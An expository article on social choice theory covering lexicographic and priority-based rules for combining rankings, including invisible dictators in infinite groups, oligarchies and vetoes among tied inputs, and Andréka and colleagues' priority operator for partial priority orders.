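A lexicographic rule therefore needs a *well-ordering*, a strict order in which every non-empty set of inputs has a first member. The first input that doesn't tie two options then decides between them. If some set had no first member, its inputs could all rank x above y while every other input tied x and y, and no input would decide. The order can continue past an infinite list, so an auditor could come after infinitely many years and decide only if every year ties the options.

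Eisermann characterises these rules for infinite groups by requiring that, whichever inputs are indifferent, there is always a smallest set among the rest that can decide. Finite groups always meet this requirement. Rules that meet it and satisfy IIA and Pareto for weak preference correspond one to one to well-orderings of some or all of the inputs. Under strong Pareto, the ordering must include every input.

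Eisermann also gives a rule without the property, which ranks x at least as high as y if all but finitely many inputs do. When the inputs are years, it ranks x above y in the example above, and it has no dictator, since no single year affects the ranking. But if x is better in odd years and y in even years, it ranks neither at least as high as the other. So the rule, though transitive, is not complete. Completing it requires deciding whether the odd or the even years prevail, and likewise for every other way of dividing the years.

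### Ultrafilters and invisible dictators

An *ultrafilter* is a consistent way to make all these decisions. It classifies each set of inputs as large or small so that the empty set is small, any set that contains a large set is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, and for any split of the inputs into two parts, one part is large.

Kirman and Sondermann (1972) showed in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* that the decisive sets of any rule satisfying weak Pareto and IIA form an ultrafilter, though Eisermann traces the essential discovery to Georges Guilbaud in 1952. In the simplest kind of ultrafilter, the decisive sets are those that contain one particular input, which is the dictator. A finite group allows only this kind, because repeatedly splitting a decisive set reduces it to a single decisive input. An infinite group also allows *free* ultrafilters, in which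 no single input or finite set of inputs is decisive. Every set that leaves out only finitely many inputs is therefore decisive.

A free ultrafilter gives a rule without a dictator. Three options have 13 possible weak orders, so grouping the inputs by ranking gives at most 13 groups. Exactly one group is large (belongs to the ultrafilter), and the outcome is that group's ranking. The rule satisfies IIA because x ranks at least as high as y in the outcome exactly when the set of inputs that rank it that way is large. It satisfies weak Pareto because the set of all inputs is large. No input is a dictator, because if one ranks x above y and all the others rank y above x, the outcome ranks y above x.

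In 1970, Peter Fishburn published the first proof that such rules exist. According to Eastaugh's *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023), Julian Blau apparently knew the result by 1960 but never published his proof. Fishburn used probability measures that give every set of voters a weight of 0 or 1 and every individual a weight of 0. The decisive sets are those of weight 1. Kirman and Sondermann credit the economist Don Brown with noticing that these sets form a free ultrafilter.

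Kirman and Sondermann called the missing dictator invisible because much of what makes a dictatorship objectionable remains. They modelled society as a continuum in which each person has no weight but groups have a size. If one divides this society into a thousand groups of equal size, one group is decisive under any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA. The same is true of a million groups, so an arbitrarily small fraction of the population can dictate the outcome.

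They also showed, as Noguchi (2010) explains in *Generic Impossibility of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, that free ultrafilters behave like idealised people whom real people can approximate. In each profile, the voters whose ranking the rule adopts form a large set. The overlap of finitely many large sets is also large, so it isn't empty. For any finite list of profiles, some actual voter therefore gets exactly his or her own ranking every time. A longer list may need a different voter, so nobody is the dictator for all profiles.

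### A succession of invisible dictators

A rule that copies the large camp's ranking is an invisible version of the top-rank-only rule, and it violates strong Pareto for the same reason. If three voters prefer x to y and all the others are indifferent, the rule ranks x and y as tied.

Takayama and Yokotani construct the corresponding version of serial dictatorship for choice rules. They assign an ultrafilter to every non-empty group of voters, so that any remaining group includes a large camp. The rule first keeps the favourites of the large camp in the whole group. It then sets aside every voter who counts all the surviving options among their favourites, finds the large camp among the remaining voters, keeps that camp's favourites, and repeats these steps. The process ends because finitely many options allow only finitely many camps. A fixed ranking breaks any remaining ties.

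The ultrafilters must be consistent with one another. Takayama and Yokotani give an example with four voters in which voter 2 decides when only voters 2 and 3 remain, but voter 3 decides when voters 2, 3 and 4 remain. The relative priority of voters 2 and 3 then depends on whether voter 4 remains. Takayama and Yokotani's *coherence* condition excludes this. If a group is large within a bigger group, the same subsets of the smaller group must be large under both groups' ultrafilters.

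They prove that, for any number of voters, a choice rule has this structure exactly when it satisfies strong unanimity, independence of infeasible alternatives and a slightly stronger form of independence of losing alternatives. With finitely many voters, the structure reduces to ordinary serial dictatorship. With infinitely many, some coherent hierarchies assign a free ultrafilter to every infinite group of voters, so one invisible dictator can follow another.

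Suppose a ranking rule for infinitely many voters satisfies strong Pareto and IIA. Then the voters have a strict priority order, and whenever only finitely many of them have a preference between two options, the highest-ranked of those decides. To see why, pick any finite group and make everyone else indifferent among all the options. The rule that remains for this group also satisfies strong Pareto and IIA, so it is lexicographic, with a strict priority order. The orders for different finite groups agree, because a larger group's order still applies when some of its members are indifferent. Together, these orders rank all the voters.

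### What the infinite case offers

According to Noguchi, Bengt Hansson showed in 1976 that, with infinitely many inputs and finitely many options, there are as many rules without a dictator as there are rules satisfying Arrow's conditions in total.

If we give up strong Pareto, some of these rules also treat any two people alike. A rule that copies the large camp gives the same outcome if two voters exchange rankings, because changing finitely many members never makes a large set small. But it doesn't treat all groups of the same size alike. If the odd-numbered voters are a large set, the even-numbered voters lose whenever the two groups disagree.

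The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also fails for infinite groups, even with strict preferences. In Takayama and Yokotani's example, the winner stays the same whenever only finitely many voters change their rankings, but an option that everyone ranks first still wins. No single voter can affect the result, so the rule has no dictator and nobody can gain by lying, but nobody has a reason to vote either.

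The most serious difficulty is that, in general, nobody can specify these rules. Eastaugh shows that, given the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the existence of a free ultrafilter on every infinite set. Those axioms can't prove that such ultrafilters exist. Adding the axiom of choice makes the proof possible but doesn't specify an ultrafilter, so it doesn't determine whether the odd or the even years should prevail.

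The difficulty is smaller if the rule has to handle only some groups and profiles. Eastaugh proves that when the voters can be numbered and the collection of groups and profiles is countable, Fishburn's theorem needs no stronger assumptions than the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result of analysis. *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, by Mihara, gives a concrete rule without a dictator and a procedure for working out which of two options it ranks higher. The procedure relies on an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no computer program can. Mihara had already shown that if the groups are all those whose membership a program can check, any rule without a dictator is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so some such help is unavoidable.

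## What happens when two inputs share the same rank?

A hospital may have several senior doctors of equal standing, all of whom outrank the junior staff. They form a *tie class*, a set of inputs that share the same place in the priority order. Placing inputs in the same class means judging them equal, which is different from not having compared them. The priority order settles any conflict between a tie class and the inputs below it, but a second rule is needed when members of the class disagree with one another, whether about treatments or, if they are sources of information, about the facts.

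### Voting inside the class

The obvious candidate is majority voting. Suppose three doctors of equal rank order treatments a, b and c like this:

| Doctor | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b |

Suppose three doctors share the same rank and choose among treatments a, b and c by majority vote. Doctors 1 and 3 prefer a to b, doctors 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and doctors 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so the majority preference is a cycle. Junior staff can't fix this by breaking ties, because every pair already has a strict winner. Adding a chief doctor above the three doesn't fully fix it either, because the cycle returns whenever the chief is indifferent among the three treatments.

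A cycle also makes choices depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose the doctors divide the treatments into two overlapping batches, vote within each batch, and then vote between the winners. If the batches are {a, b} and {b, c}, the final vote is between a and b, and a wins. If they are {a, c} and {b, c}, the final vote is between c and b, and b wins. The economist Charles Plott called a procedure "path independent" if such divisions make no difference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this idea to Arrow's defence of transitivity.

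A class of two has a similar problem. Suppose one doctor ranks the treatments c, a, b from best to worst, and the other ranks them b, c, a. The doctors split one vote each on a against b and on b against c, so both pairs tie. Transitivity then requires c and a to tie, but both doctors prefer c. This happens even though the rankings are single-peaked along the line b, c, a, which would guarantee a weak order if the number of voters were odd.

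Passing the ties down makes matters worse, because it can produce a strict cycle. Suppose the two senior doctors together put treatment c above a, but cancel out on a versus b and on b versus c. If a junior doctor who ranks the treatments a, b, c breaks those ties, a goes above b, b above c, and c above a. A lexicographic rule with a strict priority order avoids this because each input's own ties are transitive, whereas ties from a split vote may not be.

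Other voting rules don't help if they satisfy IIA. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* restates Arrow's theorem as a claim about cycles. Any rule that ranks every pair and meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity produces a cycle for some profile, though the cycle may contain ties.

### Requiring agreement

The class can instead rank x at least as high as y only when every member does. This *agreement rule* gives a transitive ranking, because if all the members rank x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then they all rank x at least as high as z. It also satisfies IIA and strong Pareto. However, it leaves a pair unranked whenever two members have opposite strict preferences, so it ranks nothing in the profile with three doctors. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) uses this rule to show that Arrow's theorem fails once rankings may be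 incomplete.

It is tempting to call such disagreements ties, which would make the outcome complete again. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, compare the two treatments in a profile where three people rank the options x, y, z; y, x, z; and x, z, y:

| Pair | Disagreement counts as a tie | Agreement rule | Share who prefer the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | tied | unranked | 2/3 |
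| y and z | tied | unranked | 2/3 |
| x and z | x above z | x above z | 1 |

The ties violate transitivity, since x ties with y and y ties with z, yet x is above z. The unranked pairs are consistent with transitivity, because one option can be clearly better than another while neither compares with a third. For example, someone may know which of two apartments is better but be unable to compare either with a house. Eisermann interprets an unranked pair as one that the available information leaves undecided, and a tie as a judgement that the options are equally good.

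### Why tied inputs block each other

Under the agreement rule, each member of the class has a veto. This might look like a defect of one cautious rule, but Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, shows that it follows from IIA, weak Pareto and transitivity. (A quasi-ordering is a transitive ranking that may leave pairs unranked.)

Suppose a rule satisfies these conditions for a finite group and at least three options. The set of all inputs is decisive, so there is a decisive set G that contains no smaller decisive set. Suppose that some members of G strictly prefer x to y. Weymark's claim is that the outcome can't rank y at least as high as x, whatever everybody else thinks. This is immediate if all the members of G prefer x. If not, keep everyone's view of x and y, and add a third option w:

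| Inputs | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G who prefer x to y | x, w, y |
| Members of G who prefer y to x | y, x, w |
| Members of G who tie x and y | x and y tied, then w |
| Inputs outside G | w above y, with x anywhere |

Every member of G prefers x to w, so the outcome puts x above w. If it also ranked y at least as high as x, it would put y above w. But only the members of G who don't prefer x to y prefer y to w, and everyone else puts w above y. Those members would then decide a pair against the opposition of everyone else, and the proof of Arrow's theorem shows, using transitivity but not completeness, that any set with this power is decisive. They would form a decisive set smaller than G, which is a contradiction. So the outcome does not rank y at least as high as x, and by IIA this holds in every profile with the same views of x and y.

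If two members of G have opposite strict preferences about a pair, the outcome leaves that pair unranked. If the outcome must be complete, G can therefore have only one member, a dictator, as in Eisermann's proof of Arrow's theorem.

Pareto for weak preference extends the result to every level of the hierarchy, because whenever the earlier deciders are indifferent, at most one input can decide next. So if the combined ranking is complete, only inputs that never affect it can share a rank.

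Weak Pareto alone rules out shared ranks only at the top of the priority order. Below the top, inputs that share a rank can still settle a single pair of alternatives. For example, staff can vote on two alternatives when the chief executive is indifferent between them.

### Oligarchies

If outcomes may be incomplete, the set G can have any number of members. Weymark's theorem states that under weak Pareto and IIA there is a unique group, the *oligarchy*, with two properties. When all its members strictly prefer x to y, the outcome ranks x above y, and when two of its members have opposite strict preferences about a pair, the outcome leaves that pair unranked. There can't be two oligarchies, because the members of one could all prefer x to y while a member of the other preferred y to x. The first group's preferences would then require the outcome to rank x above y, and the second group's would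 prevent it.

A dictator is an oligarchy of one, and the opposite extreme is the agreement rule applied to the whole group. Weymark describes the choice between them as a trade-off between sharing power and ranking as many pairs as possible. Agreement quickly becomes rarer as oligarchs are added. If nobody ties x and y and every pattern of views is counted once, two oligarchs agree about the pair in half the cases, three in a quarter, and ten in 1 case out of 512.

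Weymark proves that the agreement rule is the only rule with transitive outcomes that satisfies IIA, strong Pareto and anonymity. So if "same rank" means that two inputs could exchange their rankings without changing the outcome, we must either use the agreement rule or give up transitivity, IIA or strong Pareto.

Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969, had already found oligarchies in a different way. He kept completeness but required only strict preference, not ties, to be transitive. This gives what he called a "liberum veto oligarchy", in which a disagreement between oligarchs produces a tie. He thought it a bad form of government at any size, because a small oligarchy ignores everyone outside it and a large one is "paralyzed by the slightest controversy" (quoted by Duddy and Piggins).

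The paralysis matters less if the group only needs to pick something acceptable. Any finite list contains at least one undominated option, one that no other option beats. With the rankings c, a, b and b, c, a, the agreement rule puts c above a and leaves b unranked against both. Options b and c are therefore undominated, and the class can discard a. Weymark notes that his oligarchies and Gibbard's leave the same undominated options if no individual is indifferent between any two options.

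The dictator returns if we also require every outcome to contain either a best option, ranked at least as high as all the others, or a worst one. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, prove that some input is then a "weak dictator", whose strict preferences the outcome never reverses. This conclusion is modest, because every oligarch has this power. *Graph Aggregation* gives a stronger version of the theorem, with a full dictator. When the inputs are weak orders, this version follows from the oligarchs' veto. If two oligarchs rank all the options in exactly opposite ways, their vetoes leave every pair unranked, so there is neither a best option nor a worst one. The oligarchy can therefore have only one member.

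Duddy and Piggins try to weaken the veto itself. They object that one dissenter has the same effect as an even split, and they propose allowing degrees of preference. Under their proportional rule, the degree to which the group prefers x to y is the share of people who do, which gives the 2/3, 2/3 and 1 in the table above. One dissenter can keep the degree below 1 but can't reduce it to 0.

Whether this rule is transitive depends on how transitivity is defined for degrees of preference. With the rankings c, a, b and b, c, a, half prefer a to b, half prefer b to c, and none prefer a to c. The rule therefore fails if positive support for a over b and for b over c must always yield positive support for a over c. Duddy and Piggins prove that under such a requirement every oligarch regains the full veto. Weaker requirements allow the milder veto. For example, shares always satisfy the condition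 that support for x over z is at least the sum of the support for x over y and for y over z, minus 1. The group still has to decide what to do with a preference of degree 2/3, and if it acts on every preference above one half, it is using majority voting, which can produce cycles.

### When part of the class is indifferent

The agreement rule is unambiguous for a tie class at the bottom of the hierarchy. If other inputs rank below the class, we also need to specify whether they decide the outcome when some members of the class are indifferent and others are not.

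Let voters 1 and 2 share the top rank, with voter 3 below them. Voter 1 prefers a to b, voter 2 is indifferent, and voter 3 prefers b to a. Eisermann defines two rules for such tiers, and they disagree here:

- The *no-objection rule*, which he calls the lexicographic voting rule, goes to the highest tier in which somebody has a strict preference. That tier decides by the agreement rule. Voter 1 prefers a and voter 2 doesn't object, so the outcome puts a above b, and voter 3 has no say.
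- The *full-agreement rule*, his "strong" lexicographic rule, lets a tier settle the pair alone only if all its members strictly prefer the same option. Until that happens, each further tier gains a veto. Voter 2's indifference therefore brings in voter 3, who vetoes a over b. Voter 1 still vetoes b over a, so the pair remains unranked.

If voter 3 had been indifferent or preferred a, both rules would have put a above b. Under the full-agreement rule, voter 3 can block voter 1 but never overrule them. The two rules are the same if every tier above the lowest has just one member.

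Eisermann's classification covers all the intermediate possibilities, assuming IIA, Pareto for weak preference and at least three options. Let N be a set of inputs that tie two options. A set of other inputs is *decisive relative to N* if, whenever all its members strictly prefer the same option, that option ranks higher however the remaining inputs rank the two. With finitely many inputs, there is always a smallest such set, V(N), and each of its members has a veto. To rank x and y, let N be all the inputs that tie them. If the members of V(N) all prefer the same option, it ranks higher. If they disagree, the pair is unranked. If V(N) is empty, the options tie.

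A rule therefore amounts to a list that gives V(N) for every N. Eisermann proves that a list describes a valid rule exactly when it meets two conditions, and that different lists describe different rules:

1. If more inputs become indifferent, everyone else who had a veto keeps it, though others may gain one.
2. If inputs without a veto become indifferent, the set of inputs with a veto doesn't change.

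These conditions make the outcome transitive. Suppose the outcome ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. Let N be the inputs that tie all three, and take any member of V(N). By the first condition, this input either still has a veto over x and y, and so prefers x, or ties them. The same holds for y and z. Since the input doesn't tie all three options, it strictly prefers x to z, as does every other member of V(N). Some inputs outside N may tie x and z while ranking y elsewhere, but they have no veto, so by the second condition their indifference changes nothing. The outcome therefore ranks x at least as high as z.

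Eisermann's example of a rule that fits neither definition has three voters. Voters 1 and 2 decide together if neither is indifferent. If voter 2 is indifferent, voter 1 decides alone, but if voter 1 is indifferent, voters 2 and 3 must agree. The following table shows who has a veto under each rule:

| Who is indifferent | No-objection rule | Eisermann's example | Full-agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
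| Nobody, or only voter 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Only voter 1 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Only voter 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Voters 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Voters 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voters 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the full-agreement rule, voter 3 stands in for whichever senior voter is indifferent. In Eisermann's example, voter 3 stands in for voter 1 but not for voter 2. Under the no-objection rule, voter 3 counts only when both senior voters are indifferent. If voter 1 is indifferent, voter 2 prefers a and voter 3 prefers b, the example leaves the pair unranked, whereas the no-objection rule puts a above b. If voter 1 prefers a, voter 2 is indifferent and voter 3 still prefers b, the example puts a above b, whereas the full-agreement rule leaves the pair unranked.

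For every rule in the classification, there is exactly one arrangement of tiers that places it between the two tiered rules, full-agreement and no-objection. If the full-agreement rule ranks x at least as high as y, so does the rule in question, and if the rule in question does, so does the no-objection rule. The top tier is the smallest decisive set, the next is the smallest set that decides when the top tier is indifferent, and so on.

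A priority order with ties can allow more than one rule. For two inputs, IIA and strong Pareto allow two rules with complete outcomes, one for each strict order. Dropping completeness adds only the agreement rule. For three inputs, dropping completeness raises the number of rules from 6 to 22, although there are only 13 ways to rank three inputs with ties allowed. Each arrangement with two inputs tied above the third has four rules, namely the two tiered rules, Eisermann's example and its mirror image. The other ten arrangements have one rule each.

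### A strict order, an incomplete outcome, or no IIA

When members share a rank, the group has three main options, and each means giving something up. Putting the tied members in a strict order preserves completeness, transitivity and IIA, but one member then prevails over an equal whenever they disagree. Drawing lots for the order before anyone knows the members' rankings makes the choice of order fair, but the outcome takes no more account of the loser's views.

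Accepting an incomplete outcome keeps the members equal. Duddy and Piggins find transitivity more compelling than completeness, and cite the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. But if the group must eventually act on an unranked pair, something else will settle it. Letting a lower-ranked input settle such pairs one at a time can produce a cycle, as in the junior doctor example. The gaps can always be filled without creating a cycle, but by Arrow's theorem, no method of filling them in every profile can satisfy IIA without a dictator.

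The remaining option is to give up IIA, for example by using the Borda count within the class. With the three doctors, every treatment gets six points, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie. The Borda count always produces a weak order, as does a weighted average if the inputs supply scores, so the class can be treated as a single input in a strict priority order and the lexicographic rule works as before. IIA then fails only for pairs that all the higher-ranked inputs leave tied.

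Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that IIA is too strong. Suppose 45% of a class rank the options x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, x gets 245 points per hundred members, y gets 210 and z gets 145. If the 45% move z to the bottom, everyone still ranks x and y in the same order relative to each other, but y now beats x by 255 points to 245. Maskin considers this reasonable, because placing z between x and y suggests a larger difference in how much a person values x and y. For instance, if someone's valuations of the three options are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gap between x and y is 1/2 when z lies between them and 1/4 when it doesn't.

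The usual defence of IIA is that it prevents spoilers, such as a minor candidate who takes first places from a similar rival and lets a third candidate win. Maskin shows that a weaker condition is enough to prevent them. Under this condition, the outcome's ranking of x and y may depend on the other options only through how many of them each input places between x and y. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with anonymity, equal treatment of the options and some mild requirements.

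Under the Borda count, the result between two options can depend on which other options are available. If x and y were the only options in Maskin's example, y would win by 55 to 45. Adding z makes x win, although z comes last, so whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result. Voters can also exploit the Borda count by ranking a strong rival of their favourite last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the political scientist Iain McLean's warning that without independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) "you have gross manipulability". The objection about strategic voting has little force when the inputs are criteria or measuring instruments, because they don't vote strategically.

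When two or three experts share a rank, leaving some pairs unranked seems best, because it shows exactly where the experts disagree and a decision-maker can look for further evidence on those pairs. In a large class, almost every pair would be unranked, so IIA seems the better condition to give up, provided that nobody with a stake in the result controls the list of options.

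## What if some inputs are not ranked against each other?

A patient may trust a heart specialist and a kidney specialist more than her family doctor without knowing which specialist to trust more. Putting the specialists in one tie class would treat them as equally trustworthy, a judgement she hasn't made. Her priority order is *partial*, meaning that it is transitive and never puts an input above itself, but leaves some inputs unranked against each other.

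In *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*, Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens (2002) extend the lexicographic rule to partial priority orders. They began with defaults, which are rules of thumb that hold unless something more important contradicts them. For example, "penguins don't fly" takes priority over "birds fly", but neither has a natural rank relative to "shops close on Sundays".

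Their *priority operator* uses one formula. The outcome ranks x at least as high as y exactly when, for every input i, either

- i ranks x at least as high as y, or
- some input with higher priority than i strictly prefers x to y.

An input can therefore block x unless somebody above it strictly prefers x.

If the priority order ranks every two inputs against each other, with no ties, this is the ordinary lexicographic rule. Take the highest-ranked input that doesn't tie x and y, and suppose it ranks x above y. Every input above it ties the two options, and it overrides every input below it, so the outcome ranks x at least as high as y. No input overrides it, so the outcome ranks x strictly higher.

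Now consider the three advisers again. P ties a and b above c, Q ranks b, c, a, and R ranks c, a, b. Let P and Q both outrank R, but leave them unranked against each other. P has no objection to b over a, Q prefers b, and Q overrides R's preference for a. So b ranks above a. P and Q both prefer b to c, so b also ranks above c. P prefers a to c and Q prefers c to a, and since nobody outranks either of them, a and c stay unranked. Other priority orders give other results:

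| Priority order | Outcome |
|---|---|
| P, then Q, then R | b, a, c |
| P and Q above R | b above a and c, which are unranked |
| P above Q and R | a and b above c, but unranked against each other |
| P above R, with Q unranked against both | b above c, with a unranked against both |
| No adviser above another | nothing ranked |

You can predict these outcomes by listing every strict priority order consistent with the partial one, applying the lexicographic rule to each, and keeping only what all the results have in common. In the fourth row, the possible orders are P, Q, R; P, R, Q; and Q, P, R. They give b, a, c; a, b, c; and b, c, a, respectively. The only ranking common to all three is b above c.

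This works for any finite group. Filling a gap in the partial order can only add cases where one input overrides another, so every ranking it establishes also holds under every strict order that completes it. Conversely, suppose x does not rank at least as high as y under the partial order. Then some input i does not rank x at least as high as y, and no input above i ranks x strictly higher. The partial order can be completed by placing the inputs above i first, then i, then the rest. Since this puts no new inputs above i, x still does not rank at least as high as y.

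Leaving two inputs unranked therefore amounts to accepting only the conclusions that hold whichever one comes first. If the patient later decides to put the heart specialist first, she may be able to rank more treatments, but she won't have to reverse any earlier ranking.

### Why there need not be a dictator

An input that outranks all the others is a dictator, even if many of the others are not ranked against each other. If several inputs have no input above them, they form an oligarchy in Weymark's sense, and each has a veto. The priority operator can avoid the single dictator of Arrow's theorem because its output can leave some alternatives incomparable.

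Leaving a few pairs unranked is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem, however. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) contains a version that assumes only that the outcome's strict preference is *negatively transitive*, rather than that the outcome is transitive and complete. Negatively transitive means that if x is not strictly above y, and y is not strictly above z, then x is not strictly above z. Together with weak Pareto and IIA, this condition still implies a dictator. The priority operator avoids this result because it can violate negative transitivity. In the fourth row of the table, b is not above a, and a is not above c, yet b is above c.

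### Is it the only such rule?

Andréka and colleagues prove that their generalised lexicographic rule is the only way of combining preference relations that satisfies certain natural conditions, similar to Arrow's. No rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, but this one satisfies the most important ones that don't require completeness. It satisfies IIA because the formula for x and y uses only how the inputs rank x and y. It also satisfies strong Pareto, because if no input ranks y above x, then no input blocks x, and nothing can override an input that ranks x strictly above y.

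With three inputs, we can check the uniqueness claim against Eisermann's classification, which allows 22 rules under IIA and strong Pareto when outcomes may be incomplete. There are 19 partial orders of three inputs:

- 6 rank all three strictly.
- 3 put one input above two that are unranked against each other.
- 3 put two unranked inputs above the third.
- 6 rank one input above another and leave the third unranked against both.
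- 1 ranks nobody.

Each priority order gives a different rule. The six orders with a single comparison give the asymmetric rules, in which the junior voter stands in for one senior voter but not the other. The three remaining rules are the full-agreement rules for two equals above a third input. The priority operator can produce these too if an input may appear more than once in the priority order. If one copy of R is below P only and another is below Q only, R's objection to x fails only if P and Q both strictly prefer x, because each copy must be overridden separately. So all 22 rules are priority operators.

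For two inputs, *Priority Product Update as Social Choice* (2007) arrives at the same three rules as Eisermann, the two strict orders and the agreement rule, but from different conditions. It also allows the inputs themselves to leave pairs unranked. An input can then take four positions on x and y: prefer x, prefer y, tie them or leave them unranked. The result treats all options alike and depends only on the inputs' views of the pair, so a rule is a table with four rows and four columns. The other conditions fill it in:

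- *Abstentions*: if some inputs are indifferent, the others determine the outcome.
- *Closed agenda*: the outcome for a pair is always the view of one of the inputs.
- *Overruling*: if one input's view prevails over another's once, it always does.

If the two inputs disagree about x and y, closed agenda requires one of them to prevail, and overruling then requires the same input to prevail in every other disagreement. The only possible rules therefore make one input the leader and the other the follower, and either input can be the leader.

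To allow the agreement rule, the notes replace closed agenda with two milder conditions. If the inputs agree, their view is the outcome, and if an input changes its view to move closer to the outcome, the outcome stays the same. Suppose one input prefers x, the other prefers y, and neither overrules the other. The outcome can't be a tie. If it were, the second input could move closer to it by becoming indifferent, and the tie would have to remain. But abstentions would then put x above y. So the pair stays unranked.

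These conditions include overruling instead of transitivity. That makes the theorem less persuasive as an argument for hierarchy, since overruling already assumes that whoever wins one conflict wins them all. The notes concede that this assumption goes against the spirit of democracy. The 22-rule classification is better evidence, because its hierarchy follows from IIA, strong Pareto and transitivity.

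The table for a leader and a follower also shows that a tie and a gap have different effects. If the leader ties x and y, the follower decides. If the leader leaves them unranked, they stay unranked in the outcome, whatever the follower thinks. The formula treats a missing view as an objection in both directions, so a leader who has no opinion and is happy for someone else to decide should report a tie.

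### Two operators

Andréka and colleagues show that two operations, "but" and "on the other hand", are enough to build every priority operator on finitely many inputs. Here x and y stand for inputs or combinations of inputs, not options. "But", written x/y, gives x priority and uses y to break x's ties. "On the other hand", written x ‖ y, is the agreement rule for x and y.

These are enough because we can take each input in turn, combine everything above it, and give the result priority over that input. We then apply the agreement rule to all the combinations. For example, if input 1 is above 3 and 4, and input 2 is above only 4, the result is (1/3) ‖ ((1 ‖ 2)/4). Input 1 appears twice because no expression that uses each input once describes this order.

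Girard (2008), in *Modal Logic for Belief and Preference Change*, lists the equations that govern the two operations:

- x ‖ x = x, and x/x = x.
- x ‖ y = y ‖ x.
- Brackets don't matter in x ‖ y ‖ z or in x/y/z.
- x/(y ‖ z) = (x/y) ‖ (x/z).
- (x/y) ‖ y = x ‖ y.

Every equation that holds for all preference relations follows from the ones listed. The last equation means that giving x priority over y makes no difference if y must agree anyway.

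The equation (x ‖ y)/z = (x/z) ‖ (y/z) is false, although it looks as if it belongs on the list. If x and y are the senior inputs and z is the junior one, the left side is the no-objection rule and the right side is the full-agreement rule. The two rules differ when x and z disagree and y is indifferent.

Repeating an input in the formula doesn't really represent expertise, although Girard suggests it can. Girard's example is a committee on climate change that gives physicists more weight on physics and geologists more weight on geology. But the formula applies the same priority order to every pair of options, so a physicist who is above the geologists in one place and below them in another has both positions on every question. To represent expertise, the priority order would have to vary with the subject.

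### What survives combination

When a priority operator combines finitely many transitive rankings, the outcome is transitive. Velázquez-Quesada proves this even for priority orders that contain both ties and inputs that are not ranked against each other.

Even if every input is complete (it ranks every pair), the outcome is guaranteed to be complete only if the priority order is strict and has no gaps. Suppose two inputs are unranked against each other and have opposite preferences about a pair that all the other inputs tie. The outcome then leaves that pair unranked.

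With infinitely many inputs, the outcome may not be transitive. In the earlier example of an endless project, later years override earlier ones. Suppose the options rank z, x, y from best to worst in odd years and y, z, x in even years. The outcome ranks x at least as high as y, because every even year is overridden by a later odd year that ranks x above y. It also ranks y at least as high as z, because every odd year is overridden by a later even year that ranks y above z. Transitivity would then require the outcome to rank x at least as high as z, but it doesn't, because z is above x in every year. The failure comes from the endless chain of higher and higher priorities, which a finite group can't contain.

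With finitely many transitive inputs, the operator also preserves the absence of infinite sequences of options in which each is strictly better than the last. This matters because such a sequence may leave no best option to choose. Suppose no input contains such a sequence but the outcome does. An input with no others above it must rank each option in the sequence at least as high as the one before. It can rank the next option strictly higher only finitely often, so from some point on it ties them all. The same argument then applies to the inputs just below it, and so on down the order until every input ties the remaining options, which contradicts the outcome's strict preferences.

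The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lexicographic order* gives the classical version of this result, that a lexicographic product of finitely many well-ordered sets is well-ordered. The result fails for infinitely many inputs, even when they are strictly ordered from a first member. For example, if each year counts only as good or bad and earlier years take priority, a project with one good year followed by bad ones is worse than one with two good years followed by bad ones, which is worse than one with three, and so on without end.

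### Friends choosing a film

In the film example, Velázquez-Quesada uses the priority operator to work out each friend's revised preferences. The friends' reliability orders may contain both ties and gaps. The four start with these preferences:

| Friend | Preferences over films 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| A | 2 first, with 1 and 3 unranked |
| B | 3, 2, 1 |
| C | 1 and 3 tied, then 2 |
| D | 1 first, then 2 and 3 tied |

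A considers D the most reliable, then B, then A, then C. D puts film 1 first and ties films 2 and 3, and B breaks the tie in favour of film 3, so A's new ranking is 1, 3, 2. A's old favourite, film 2, is now last. A's own preferences had no effect because D and B had already settled the order.

B considers D more reliable than A, and considers B and C equally reliable, but doesn't rank either of them against A or D. So D can override A, but no one else can be overridden. Film 1 stays unranked against both others because D prefers it and B doesn't. Films 2 and 3 also stay unranked against each other because B prefers 3, A prefers 2, and D, who is indifferent, doesn't override A. B started with a complete ranking and ends up with no preferences.

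This may fairly describe someone who has heard too many opinions, but B still needs to pick a film. Velázquez-Quesada offers another reading, in which the new preferences are only what each friend announces to keep the discussion going. The reliability order might then rank people by how much a friend wants to please them.

Tying two inputs in a reliability order has a different effect from leaving them unranked against each other. Under Velázquez-Quesada's rule, an input loses to a higher tie class only if every member of the class strictly prefers the other option. An input tied with no other counts as a class of one. So if two tied seniors rank above a junior, they follow the full-agreement rule, and the junior has a veto if either senior is indifferent. If the two seniors are unranked against each other, they follow the no-objection rule, and either of them can override the junior.

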